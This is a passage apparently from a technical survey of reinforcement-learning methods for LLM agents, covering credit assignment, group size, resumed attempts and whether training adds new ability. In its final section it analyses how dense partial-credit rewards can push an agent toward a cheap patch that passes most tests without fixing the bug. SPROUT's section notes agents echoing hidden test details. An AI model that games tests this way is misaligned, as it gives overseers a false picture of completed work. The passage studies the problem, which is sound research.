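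The method requires a short, known answer. A bug can have many correct repairs, so the probability of the original patch is a poor measure of progress. The probability of a CTF flag made of random characters would be a worse one, because the model can't predict the flag until it appears on the screen. The turn that printed the flag would therefore receive nearly all the credit, even if earlier turns had done the work of finding the weakness.

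Li (2026), in *AgentOPSD*, uses a hint instead of the answer. During training, the same model scores each action twice, once with a relevant piece of advice from a library of skills and once without it. If the advice makes the action more probable, this counts as evidence that the rollout is heading for success:

$$e_k = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k, \text{hint})}{\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

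The method starts from the group's success rate and updates it after every turn by adding $e_k$ to the log-odds. Suppose the rate is 25%, and the hint makes each of the next three actions three times as probable. If earlier evidence keeps its full weight, the estimate rises to 50%, then 75%, then 90%. The third action moves the estimate less than the first two because success already looked likely. Each turn's share of the advantage depends on how far it moved the estimate. The method limits this adjustment so that it can never turn a reward into a penalty.

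On ALFWorld, AgentOPSD raised success from 75.0% under GRPO to 84.4% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 81.2% to 89.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier method that used the same hints but scored each turn separately reached 88.4% with the 7-billion-parameter model, so most of the gain at that size did not depend on the running estimate. AgentOPSD requires a second scoring pass and a suitable skill library, but no critic or extra rollouts.

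### Tracing the verifier's conditions

A verifier that returns one number often checks several conditions to produce it. In WebShop, for example, the product must have the right category, options and price. VICT links each condition to the actions that affected it. Choosing the colour can then receive credit for the colour condition, and the final purchase for all the conditions it settles.

Programmers first rewrite the verifier as separate conditions and confirm that together they reproduce the original verdict. The system then links a condition to an action only if the record shows that the action changed the relevant state, revealed the evidence, confirmed the choice or broke a rule. It measures how much the conditions matter by changing their values in the verifier and recalculating the score. The resulting credit adjusts the GRPO advantage by a limited amount. A turn with no reliable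 link to a condition keeps its original credit.

VICT raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.6% to 93.7% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 83.6% on WebShop. When Li and colleagues linked conditions to randomly chosen actions instead, the model scored 79.4% and 67.3%, close to GRPO, so the gains depended on correct links. They caution that a link does not prove that the action caused the success.

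The adapters for the environments took 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and training took 12% to 17% longer on the two main benchmarks. The method was not tried on software repair, where each hidden test would be a natural condition.

The table gives each method's largest gain in the studies above. For the critic, the comparison is with GRPO using the same token restriction.

| Method | Main extra requirement | Largest gain over GRPO | Tasks |
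|---|---|---|---|
| SAO | A critic | 4.3 points in mathematics, 2.8 in coding | Mathematics, coding |
| GiGPO | Repeated states | 13.9 points, household | Household, shopping, search, applications |
| ProVer | New continuations and a judge | 6.7 points, household | Household, shopping, search |
| TRACE | A short known answer | 8.0 points, web search | Search |
| AgentOPSD | A library of hints | 9.4 points, household | Household |
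| VICT | A rewritten verifier | 24.9 points, shopping | Household, shopping, customer service |

These gains cannot be ranked against each other because the studies used different models and settings. Even for the same 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the GRPO baseline is 77.6% in the VICT study and 81.2% in the AgentOPSD study.

### When concentrating credit does harm

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues questioned whether better-placed credit is what agents need in *Coverage, Not Targeting* (September 2026). They used the retail part of $\tau^2$-bench, in which an agent serves a customer by changing records in a database. Their main experiment used Qwen3-14B.

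The experiment separates the effect of credit from the effect of data. For each of five random seeds, the untrained model made six attempts at each of eight tasks, and these rollouts formed one batch. Every version of the training started from that same model, used the same batch and made a single policy update. With more updates, each version would have collected different rollouts, so a difference in scores could have come from the data.

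Four versions distributed the reward as follows:

- **Sparse:** each rollout earns 1 or 0, and every turn receives the resulting advantage.
- **Dense and even:** the reward is the share of the required database changes that the agent made, and every turn receives the resulting advantage $A$.
- **Dense and targeted:** the same $A$ goes only to the turns where the database moved closer to its required state, in proportion to their progress.
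- **Dense and shuffled:** the targeted credits go to randomly chosen turns instead.

The shuffled version is a control that concentrates credit as much as the targeted version but contains no information about which turns made progress. If choosing the right turns helps, the targeted version should score higher.

Zhou and colleagues tested each model on 19 other tasks, with four attempts per task. For the main score, they looked at the database fields that needed to change and averaged the share that ended with the correct value.

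| Version | Score | Change from untrained model | Difference from dense and even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.522 | – | -0.041 |
| Sparse | 0.484 | -0.038 | -0.079 |
| Dense and even | 0.563 | +0.041 | – |
| Dense and targeted | 0.510 | -0.012 | -0.053 |
| Dense and shuffled | 0.513 | -0.016 | -0.052 |

Concentrating credit lowered the score by about 0.05, whether the turns were well chosen or random. The targeted version scored below the even one on all five seeds and completely succeeded less often (34.0% compared with 40.3%). The shuffled version has only four seeds, so its differences from the other versions are calculated on those four.

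The result for random turns is less certain. The 95% interval for the difference between shuffled and targeted credit runs from -0.07 to +0.10, so this experiment alone could have missed a useful effect of targeting. A second benchmark, BFCL V3, gives stronger evidence that targeting doesn't help. Over eight seeds, targeted credit lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points, and shuffled credit lowered it by 3.4.

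### The share of the chain that a verifier exposes

For example, to exchange one product for another, the agent has to look up the customer, find the order, find the replacement and then record the exchange. Only the last action changes the database, so targeted credit goes entirely to that action, even though the agent could not have taken it without the identifiers that the earlier lookups returned.

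Zhou and colleagues call the number of necessary steps $C$ and the number that the verifier's signal exposes $k$. Their measure, verifier information density, is

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

In 98% of the $\tau^2$-bench rollouts, all the visible progress occurred in one turn, so $k = 1$. The necessary chain had five to eight steps, which gives a $V_d$ between 0.12 and 0.20, or about 0.15. If a method gives credit only to turns with visible progress, $V_d$ is also its chain coverage, the share of necessary turns that receive any credit. Spreading credit evenly over all turns gives a chain coverage of 1.

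They built an artificial 12-turn task, with a small network as the agent, to find out when targeting becomes worthwhile. A necessary turn counted only if all earlier necessary turns were correct. When the verifier exposed no individual steps, the targeted method scored 0.10 and the even method 0.53. When it exposed every step, the targeted method scored 0.89 and the even method still scored 0.53. The two methods scored the same at a $V_d$ of about 0.81, and the crossover stayed between 0.75 and 0.91 for chains of 4 to 10 steps.

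The figure of 0.8 has not been confirmed in a language model. When Zhou and colleagues used answer labels to expose more steps to an 8-billion-parameter model, concentrated credit still did no better than even credit. However, a further test supports the importance of coverage. They used ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-use model, over 20 seeds and kept the total credit per rollout constant. Placing all of it on one turn lowered success by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over every turn. Placing it on about three turns lowered success by 1.7 points, and placing it on every tool call made no clear difference.

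The random control may also fail because it uses only 48 rollouts. Over many rollouts, random placement would reach every turn equally often and the credit would even out, but with so few it mainly adds noise. Credit that always goes to the final database change never reaches the lookups, however large the batch is. The two versions could therefore score similarly after one small update and still diverge in longer training.

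### Does the result hold in full training?

A single update cannot show how an agent changes the rollouts it will later learn from, and it is weak evidence about whether sparse rewards work over hundreds of steps. Earlier examples, such as Golubev and colleagues' coding agent, improved substantially with sparse rewards. In Zhou and colleagues' batches, about 35% of the groups gave no signal under the sparse reward, so the update depended on roughly five of the eight tasks.

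The experiments that showed an effect used short chains and models with at most 14 billion parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter model, how credit was distributed made no measurable difference. That model completed the necessary lookups in only 24% of rollouts, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

Ma and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, because they trained agents fully and repeated each run three times. Their method, ProCredit, runs AppWorld's acceptance checks after every turn. Let $\Phi_t$ be the share of checks passed after turn $t$. The value assigned to a turn is the final result plus all the progress from that turn onwards:

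$$G_t = R + 0.5\,(\Phi_T - \Phi_{t-1})$$

ProCredit subtracts the group's average from each of these values and adds the result to the advantage of the whole rollout. Suppose a task has three checks, and the agent reads a list of alarms before changing one of them correctly. The reading turn and the changing turn receive equal credit, because the progress has not yet been made when either begins. The turn after the change receives $0.5/3 \approx 0.17$ less. Necessary lookups thus share the credit for the change they made possible.

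A second version used the same checks but added the final progress only to the score of the whole rollout. Comparing the two versions isolates the effect of crediting progress by turn.

| Model size | GRPO | Progress credited to whole rollout | Progress credited by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3% | 65.4% | 71.5% |
| 9 billion | 72.8% | 74.8% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.7% |

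Turn-level credit helped at all three model sizes, though its advantage over the best outcome-only method almost disappeared in the largest model. RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other rollouts as its baseline, reached 78.5% with that model.

These gains are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' results because ProCredit, ProVer and VICT keep the ordinary advantage on every turn and add a correction, whereas the harmful versions removed credit from most turns. In ProVer and VICT, random corrections left scores close to those of GRPO, while informed ones raised them. Good targeting can therefore help once every necessary turn has some credit. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues distributed credit according to the progress still to come, the score was 4.5 points higher than when they limited credit to the visible steps.

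### Tests after every edit

Zhou and colleagues place SWE-bench among the benchmarks with $k = 1$ because its official test suite runs once, on the final patch. During training, however, developers can run the hidden tests after any edit without showing the agent the results. Cui and colleagues' SWE-MILE does this in a second copy of the environment, which repeats every action that changes the code and runs the tests while the agent continues working. Across 9,600 rollouts averaging about 47 turns, this added only about two seconds of waiting per rollout.

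Tests alone still miss many of the steps in the chain. To repair the leap-day function, the agent must find it, read it and edit it, but only the edit can change a test result. So even in this minimal chain, $V_d$ is one third, far below the crossover in the artificial task. Running the tests more often doesn't help, because searches and file reads leave the code unchanged.

SWE-MILE therefore also gives credit for finding the right files, using the list of files that the original patch changed or other labels in the data. Its measure of progress is

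$$\Phi_t = 0.05\,N_t + 0.2\left(p_t - 0.1\,\mathbf{1}[b_t > 0] - 0.5\,b_t\right)$$

where $N_t$ measures how many of the relevant files the agent has seen, $p_t$ is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and $b_t$ is the share of previously passing tests that the agent has broken. A file counts for 0.2 if its name appears in search results and for 1 once the agent has seen its contents. Each turn earns the change in $\Phi$, plus a small, discounted share of later changes. Breaking a test and then repairing it gains nothing, because the penalty cancels the later credit.

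If the leap-day repair involves one file, reading it adds up to 0.05, and an edit that fixes all the target tests adds 0.20. If the edit comes ten turns after the reading, the reading turn receives about 0.014 more. These amounts are small compared with the ordinary advantage, which is 0.86 for a successful attempt when two of the eight in its group succeed. Every turn keeps that advantage, so the method avoids the loss of coverage that Zhou and colleagues observed.

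Cui and colleagues report that ProCredit substantially improves results on software repair and on building whole repositories. It is better suited to building repositories, because the agent usually starts with an empty repository and has to satisfy hundreds or thousands of tests, so many turns can make visible progress. A small repair often goes from failing to passing in a single edit. If all the progress comes on the last turn, ProCredit gives every turn of the rollout the same credit, as GRPO does.

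An agent may need to read a file that the original developer never changed, such as one that calls the faulty function, but credit based on the list of patched files doesn't directly reward that reading. An agent with a different but correct solution may also earn less than one that follows the original patch.

Researchers did not test any of these methods on security challenges, where a flag check would fail at every turn until the agent had the flag. Critics and fresh continuations are more promising because they need only the final result. But developers would have to save the state of the target system as well as the agent's machine to restart a challenge mid-attack.

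## What can be learned from tasks the agent almost never solves?

When every attempt at a task fails, a sparse reward gives GRPO no signal, so dividing credit more precisely among turns does little to help. Developers can make more attempts, choose other tasks or help the agent reach a first success. The results also bear on a wider dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones reliable.

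### How often a group gives a signal

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. The probability of drawing such a group is the task's signal coverage. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^n$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Every other outcome is informative, so

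$$P_{\text{sig}}(p, n) = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent solves a task 5% of the time and makes 8 attempts per group, the chance that all eight fail is $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, and the chance that all eight succeed is negligible. About 34% of groups are therefore informative. With 32 attempts per group, about 81% are.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 32 | Attempts needed for 80% coverage |
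|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% | about 1,600 |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% | about 160 |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 81% | 32 |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% | 8 |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task the agent solves 95% of the time gives a signal as rarely as one it solves 5% of the time. Coverage is therefore low for hard tasks at the start of training and for mastered tasks at the end.

For a small $p$, the group size needed to reach a target coverage $\tau$ is approximately

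$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

If an agent solves a task in 1% of attempts, it needs about $\ln 0.2 / \ln 0.99 \approx 160$ attempts to have an 80% chance of at least one success. At Xiaomi's cost of about $3.50 per rollout, a group of that size would cost around $560.

Informative groups on hard tasks also produce uneven updates. If $k$ of $n$ attempts succeed, the GRPO advantages are

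$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-k}{k}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-k}}$$

A lone success among 32 attempts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{31} \approx +5.6$, and each failure gets $-1/\sqrt{31} \approx -0.18$. The update therefore depends mostly on one attempt, including any pointless or mistaken turns in it. In larger groups, a lone success gets a larger advantage but is less common. At a 5% success rate, 83% of the informative groups of 8 contain exactly one success, compared with 40% of the informative groups of 32.

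The formula applies to one task at a time, so applying it to an average over many tasks can mislead. The original model in Golubev and colleagues' experiment solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified per attempt. If every task had that success rate, the model would have solved about 70% of them at least once in ten attempts, but it solved 31%. Many tasks must therefore have had success rates far below the average, and modestly larger groups of attempts would help little on those tasks.

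### Discarding groups without a signal

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which filters out uninformative groups of attempts. It drops every group in which all attempts at a task succeeded or all failed, then draws further tasks until the batch is full, so each update uses the same number of informative groups. Without this step, that number shrinks as the model masters more tasks, and the updates become noisier.

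Adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain from five changes made to GRPO one after another, but dynamic sampling was added last, so its effect on its own could be different.

The method generates groups that it never uses. With groups of 8 attempts, it generates about three groups for each one it keeps if every task has a 5% success rate, and about thirteen if the rate is 1%. *DAPO* argues that the extra generation need not slow training much, because a system has spare capacity while it waits for its slowest response. The argument is weaker for agents, whose training systems often already use that capacity.

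Dynamic sampling also leaves hard tasks underrepresented. If half the tasks have a 1% success rate and the other half have a 50% rate, then with groups of 8 attempts, only about 7% of the groups that survive the filter come from the harder half. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the method for concentrating training on a narrow band of medium difficulty, and proposes adapting the number of attempts to the task. But plain GRPO has the same imbalance, because its uninformative groups contribute nothing to the update. Dynamic sampling replaces those groups with informative ones, but does not increase the share that come from hard tasks.

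The benefit is not consistent either. In experiments with groups of 8 responses, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling used more compute without improving accuracy. The paper attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove all the correct responses to a question and leave only poor ones. The original rule keeps or drops a whole group, so this could not happen under it, and the two filters may have worked differently.

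*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) further increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard mathematics problems. Pu and colleagues regard the large weight of a lone success as part of the problem, and instead try to make groups with only one success less common.

### The case for more attempts

Pu and colleagues make the strongest case that rewarding only the outcome is enough. In September 2026 they argued that the apparent limits of this approach come from two faults in training practice: groups of rollouts are too small to contain a success, and repeated training on a few tasks makes the model's behaviour too narrow. Their method, CANOPY, uses large groups, keeps the hardest tasks and makes only one update from each batch of rollouts. It also includes a KL anchor, a penalty for diverging from the original model.

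The test used AppWorld, where an agent writes and runs Python code to operate nine simulated applications with a total of 457 functions. Hidden tests check the state of the applications at the end, and the reward was sparse. The model, Qwen3-14B, had no warm start. Each of the 90 training steps used all 90 training tasks with 32 attempts per task, for a total of about 259,000 rollouts. Training took 2,690 GPU-hours. The agent could take up to 50 turns per attempt in training and used 42.5 on average.

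After training, Pu and colleagues raised the limit to 100 turns and nearly doubled the amount of text the agent could produce and receive. This improved the scores further, especially on the hardest tasks and on applications absent from training.

| Model and limit | Standard test, average of four runs | Standard test, solved at least once in four | Harder test, average of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
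| Original, 100 turns | 32.4% | 58.9% | 19.7% |
| CANOPY, 50 turns | 79.5% | 89.2% | 54.6% |
| CANOPY, 100 turns | 83.2% | 93.5% | 66.1% |

The run submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9% on the standard test, the highest result there in February 2026. The agent's average of 83.2% better reflects its normal performance. The next-best trained agent, which used the same base model, scored 75.2%. Longer attempts alone don't explain the gain, since the higher limit raised the original model's average only from 22.8% to 32.4%.

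The training records fit the coverage formula. Groups of only failures disappeared within about ten steps. Groups of only successes then became more common, and the hardest of the three difficulty levels kept giving a signal long after the easier two had stopped.

This also limits what the experiment can show about tasks that an agent almost never solves. Each task had received only about 320 attempts by the tenth step, so practice on easier tasks probably helped the agent with the harder ones. A task with a 0.1% success rate and no similar but easier tasks in the pool would have given a signal in only about 3% of its groups.

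### How much the ablations prove

In an ablation, researchers change one part of a method and retrain to see how much that part contributes. The scores below are averages of four test runs with the 50-turn limit.

| Change | Score | Difference | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – | – |
| Two updates from each batch | 62.1% | -17.4 | Twice as many updates, each from half as many rollouts |
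| Groups of 8 | 63.1% | -16.4 | A quarter as many rollouts in total |
| Hardest tasks dropped | 73.5% | -6.0 | A smaller pool of tasks |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% | -5.4 | – |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | 77.7% | -1.8 | – |

Pu and colleagues trained each version only once, so they don't know how much scores vary between training runs. Random variation in testing accounts for about half a point. They call the 1.8-point difference for partial credit suggestive rather than established because it is small.

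The agent trained with groups of 8 also practised far less, so its result reflects both the smaller groups and the shorter practice. Four groups of 8 are exactly as likely to contain at least one success as one group of 32, so four times as many steps would have given the smaller groups the same chance of finding one. At the end of training, this agent was still failing about 7% of its training attempts, while the main agent failed almost none, so it may simply have needed more training. Pu and colleagues describe a comparison with equal numbers of rollouts as the most important check still missing.

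The agent trained with two updates per batch has a similar problem. Its second update used rollouts from a slightly older version of the model, but the updates were also noisier and more numerous. The model hardly changed between the two updates, and clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens. Pu and colleagues therefore attribute the 17.4-point loss to the change as a whole, not to outdated data in particular.

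An earlier study of AppWorld came to different conclusions. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) describes LOOP, which uses the same kind of baseline as RLOO. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with LOOP, using six attempts per task, reached 72.6% on the standard test. Including the hardest tasks in training lowered performance, so the final version left them out. Reusing rollouts for several updates did no harm.

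Pu and colleagues attribute the harm from hard tasks to LOOP's small groups. Six attempts at a task with a 5% success rate include both successes and failures only 26% of the time. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because LOOP rewarded agents for the share of tests they passed, so a group could give a training signal without a single success. CANOPY's ablation also compared training with and without the hard tasks only in groups of 32. A direct test would repeat that comparison with small groups, which Pu and colleagues did not do.

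They also applied their approach to software repair, training the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 tasks from 1,667 repositories, none of which appear in SWE-bench Verified. Attempts could last 80 turns, and each took enough compute that they reduced the groups to 16 attempts. The average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a higher limit at test time.

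This shows that the approach works on real code, but not that large groups caused the improvement, since there was no comparison with smaller groups or ordinary GRPO. The reward also differed from the one for AppWorld. An attempt that produced no usable patch received -0.2, and one whose patch failed the tests received 0, so the agent could still learn to submit a usable patch from a group with no successes.

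Even if outcome-only training is enough for a high score, other rewards may work better, as Ma and colleagues' turn-level credit did on the same benchmark. Their scores are not directly comparable with CANOPY's because the models and limits differed.

### Warm starts and easier tasks

A warm start can produce successes before reinforcement learning begins. In Golubev and colleagues' experiment, it added 12 percentage points to the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agent solved at least once in ten attempts. If the training tasks behaved similarly, about 12% of them could begin to give a learning signal in groups of ten attempts, except for any that the agent now solved every time.

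The examples in that warm start were the model's own successes, so they included no solution to a task the model had never solved. A stronger teacher model can supply such solutions, as in CTF-Dojo.

Pu and colleagues cite an earlier AppWorld agent, SAGE, whose scores collapsed without a warm start. CANOPY used no warm start and scored higher than SAGE with a smaller model. A warm start therefore isn't always necessary, at least for a model that already solves some of the tasks.

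Another option is a curriculum, which orders tasks by difficulty. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps, and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. It solves the task $0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$ of the time. On related tasks with only five steps, it succeeds $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of the time, so a group of 8 has a coverage of about 96%. If practice on the short tasks raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will solve the long task $0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$ of the time.

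This only works if the easy tasks exercise the skills the hard ones need. A security agent that has practised on weak ciphers may still be unable to exploit a memory error. Choosing tasks by their current success rate also keeps a task the agent never solves out of training until something else makes it solvable. Developers who exclude such tasks therefore need to test them again as the agent improves.

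CANOPY had no explicit curriculum, but the easier tasks provided most of the signal at first and the harder ones did so later, without anyone having to decide when to introduce them. The drawback was that the agent kept making 32 attempts at tasks it had already mastered.

### Resuming a failed attempt

An agent can also practise the difficult part of a long task by starting close to it. If the agent in the example resumes after 15 correct steps, it has only five left and succeeds 33% of the time. Three attempts from that point have a 70% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 3% for three attempts from the beginning.

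Liu, Wang and colleagues built a system for this in October 2026 (*SPROUT*). After every turn, it saves the agent's history and the whole file system, including any packages the agent has installed. It stores only the parts of the disk that changed, so frequent snapshots remain practical. The agent can't leave programs running in the background, so the system doesn't have to save the contents of memory.

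Each training group begins with two complete attempts, and the system adds three continuations of each. If either attempt succeeded, the continuations start from a selected turn without further help. If neither did, the model reviews both attempts and the verifier's diagnostics, such as which tests failed. It then chooses turns to resume from and writes the next turn for each continuation.

A successful continuation of this kind gets an advantage of 1 and an unsuccessful one gets 0. The first successful continuation of each original attempt also reinforces the earlier turns it inherited. This gives credit to sound work that would get none under plain GRPO when every attempt in the group fails, but it also reinforces any mistakes that the continuation repaired.

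The guidance could easily reveal hidden information. When Liu and colleagues gave it to the agent as a message, the agent often repeated test names or expected values from it. They therefore have the model write the guidance as one of the agent's own turns, and another check rejects turns that mention hidden tests. The training update leaves out the diagnosis, so the model learns to take the corrective step from what it would normally see.

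SPROUT is therefore not strictly outcome-only training. A list of failed tests contains more information than a single reward of 0, and the agent would not have made the guided attempts unaided. Liu and colleagues describe the update as distilling guided behaviour into the agent.

Qwen3.8-27B was trained on 2,115 software tasks chosen for their long reference solutions. Ordinary GRPO was run on the same tasks, with eight independent attempts at each.

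| Version | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | DeepSWE (113 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 hours |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 hours |

The steps took 39.5% less time because continuations did not repeat the work before the point where they resumed. The gains in ability are less even. SPROUT's advantage over the original model is equivalent to four tasks on DeepSWE and 13 on Terminal-Bench.

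GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, so it was a weak baseline. It used groups of 8 and no KL penalty, two of the practices that Pu and colleagues blame for poor results. Running GRPO with larger groups and a KL penalty would show how much of SPROUT's advantage comes from resuming attempts, but neither project did this.

Experiments without training suggest that guidance helps the agent more than resuming from a saved turn does. The model GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE on average in a single attempt, and 85.8% with up to two rounds of guided continuations, in which it resumed from a saved turn with a prewritten next step. Without the prewritten step, it solved only 49.6%. It solved 53.1% when the reviewing model knew that the attempt had failed but not which tests had failed.

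Reviewing each failure before trying again also helped. One round of eight continuations solved 76.1% of the tasks, while up to eight rounds of one continuation solved 91.2% and used about 30% fewer tokens. Increasing a single round from 4 to 32 continuations, all from the same starting material, raised the score only from 75.2% to 77.9%. However, rounds that depend on one another can't run in parallel.

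This method would probably help less with a CTF, because the reviewing model would have little to use beyond the verdict and any error messages from the attempt.

### New ability or greater reliability?

These methods try to obtain a first success that training can then reinforce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether such training ever takes a model beyond what it could already do. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

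$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A trained model can have a higher pass@1 than the original model but a lower pass@$k$ when $k$ is large. Suppose the original model has a 5% success rate on each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, but with 256 attempts at each problem it almost certainly solves both. If training raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but the model can now solve only one of the two problems, however many attempts it gets.

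Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better in a single attempt at mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems, but the original models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

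Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. When Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, they found that the original models had usually produced at least one valid solution. The programming problems also had tests that are nearly impossible to pass by guessing. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

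Yue and colleagues also increased the group size from 8 to 32 attempts, a change that Pu and colleagues consider very important. Pass@k improved slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one. However, all these tasks required a single response without feedback from an environment. They suggest that interaction over several turns might allow a model to go further.

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues tested this with agents in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026). In one of their four environments, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote programs for hard problems, saw the output and could revise its code. Before training, the model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the number of attempts no longer raised that share. Training with GRPO raised its single-attempt success rate to 64%, still below 69%.

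The paper's method reached 73%, so the agent must have learned to solve some problems that the original model had missed in all 2,048 attempts. The agent first writes a short strategy and then chooses an action that follows it. During training, the system samples strategies with more randomness than actions, and sometimes shows the agent a failed strategy and prompts it for a different one. The reward is still 1 or 0 at the end, but the agent tries more varied approaches.

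In a simulated household, the trained agent also exceeded the ceiling in a single attempt. On phone tasks and AppWorld, it exceeded the ceiling only when it too had many attempts. The method barely helped a model with 600 million parameters, which suggests that a model must already be able to propose useful strategies for the method to work. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend what the original model can do, but it uses a curriculum rather than more varied strategies.

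Pu and colleagues present CANOPY as further evidence of new ability. Their best single run solved 86.9% of the standard test, 28 points more than the original model solved at least once in four attempts. But the dispute is about what the original model can solve in hundreds or thousands of attempts, and four are far too few to show that. On AppWorld, it may be able to solve a large share of the tasks. The untrained model behind LOOP solved 87 of the 90 training tasks at least once under repeated sampling, although that model is larger.

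The table compares this evidence with results from earlier coding and office-work agents. The last column shows the trained model's results when it has the same number of attempts as the original.

| Training and tasks | Attempts | Original model, at least one success | Trained model, single attempt | Trained model, at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, programming (Szot and colleagues) | 2,048 | 69% | 64% | About the same as the original |
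| Varied strategies, programming (Szot and colleagues) | 2,048 | 69% | 73% | Higher than the original |
| ThinkingBox, office work | 20 | 89% | 61% | 88% |
| Golubev and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 31% | 39% | 58% |
| CANOPY, SWE-bench Verified | 4 | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| CANOPY, AppWorld | 4 | 59% | 83% | 94% |

Ordinary outcome-based training clearly widened the range of tasks agents solved only when the original models had just four or ten attempts. With 20 attempts, the range in ThinkingBox was almost unchanged, and with 2,048, GRPO only approached the ceiling. The tasks and models differ too much to establish a clear trend, but these results are what one would expect if training mostly made rare successes common.

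Cost helps explain why researchers rarely measure long tasks properly. Xiaomi spent roughly $1.50 to generate each rollout with its larger model. At that price, 256 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost almost $200,000.

The difference between greater reliability and new ability is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten parts, and the original model completes each one half the time. It completes the whole task in about 0.1% of attempts, and even with 256 attempts it has only a 22% chance of at least one success. If training raises the rate for each part to 95%, the agent completes the task 60% of the time. It could already do every part before training, but it would have seemed unable to solve the whole task.

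## When does partial credit help, and when does it mislead?

A dense reward can produce an update even when every attempt in a group fails. But it also trains the model to pass as many tests as possible rather than to solve the task, and some easy ways to pass tests never lead to a solution.

### How the two rewards can disagree

Suppose all eight attempts to repair the function that crashes on 29 February fail. Six of them pass three of the ten tests, and two pass five. Under a sparse reward, every GRPO advantage is zero. Under a dense reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, the mean reward is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the two better attempts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get -0.58. A sparse reward would produce the same advantages if two of the eight attempts were complete repairs.

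Whether this update helps depends on what the better attempts did. Suppose the agent can approach the bug in two ways. A safe patch catches the error and returns the date unchanged, which always passes eight of the ten tests. A real fix rewrites the calculation. One time in ten, the rewrite is correct and passes all ten tests, but otherwise it contains a mistake and passes only three.

| Approach | Average dense reward | Average sparse reward |
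|---|---|---|
| Safe patch | 0.80 | 0 |
| Real fix | $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$ | 0.10 |

The dense reward favours the approach that never solves the task, and even a success may not correct this. If a group contains four safe patches and four attempts at a real fix, one of which works, the working fix gets an advantage of +1.35, each safe patch gets +0.60, and each failed fix gets -1.25. The three failures together outweigh the one success, so on balance the update discourages attempts at a real fix.

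More generally, let $c$ be the partial score of the cheap approach, $f$ the partial score of a failed real attempt, and $q$ the chance that a real attempt succeeds. The dense reward favours the real attempt only if $q + (1-q)f > c$, which means

$$q > \frac{c - f}{1 - f}$$

In the example, the real fix would have to work more than 71% of the time. An agent that has switched to safe patches gets no practice at real fixes, so it may never reach that level. If a safe patch scores no higher than a failed attempt at a real fix, the threshold is zero or below and the problem disappears.

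Developers can also keep the sparse reward and add the partial score to it with a small weight $w$. The real fix then earns $0.10 + 0.37w$ on average and the safe patch earns $0.80w$, so the real fix earns more if $w$ is below about 0.23. If the fix worked only 5% of the time, $w$ would have to be below about 0.11. The weight therefore has to be smallest on the hardest tasks, where the agent most needs a signal.

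### Counting passed checks in T1

The largest experiment with a dense reward is T1, the 122-billion-parameter terminal agent that Yang and colleagues trained in 2026. Many of its training tasks were too hard for the model to complete at first. The reward was the number of passed checks, $P$, divided by a constant:

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

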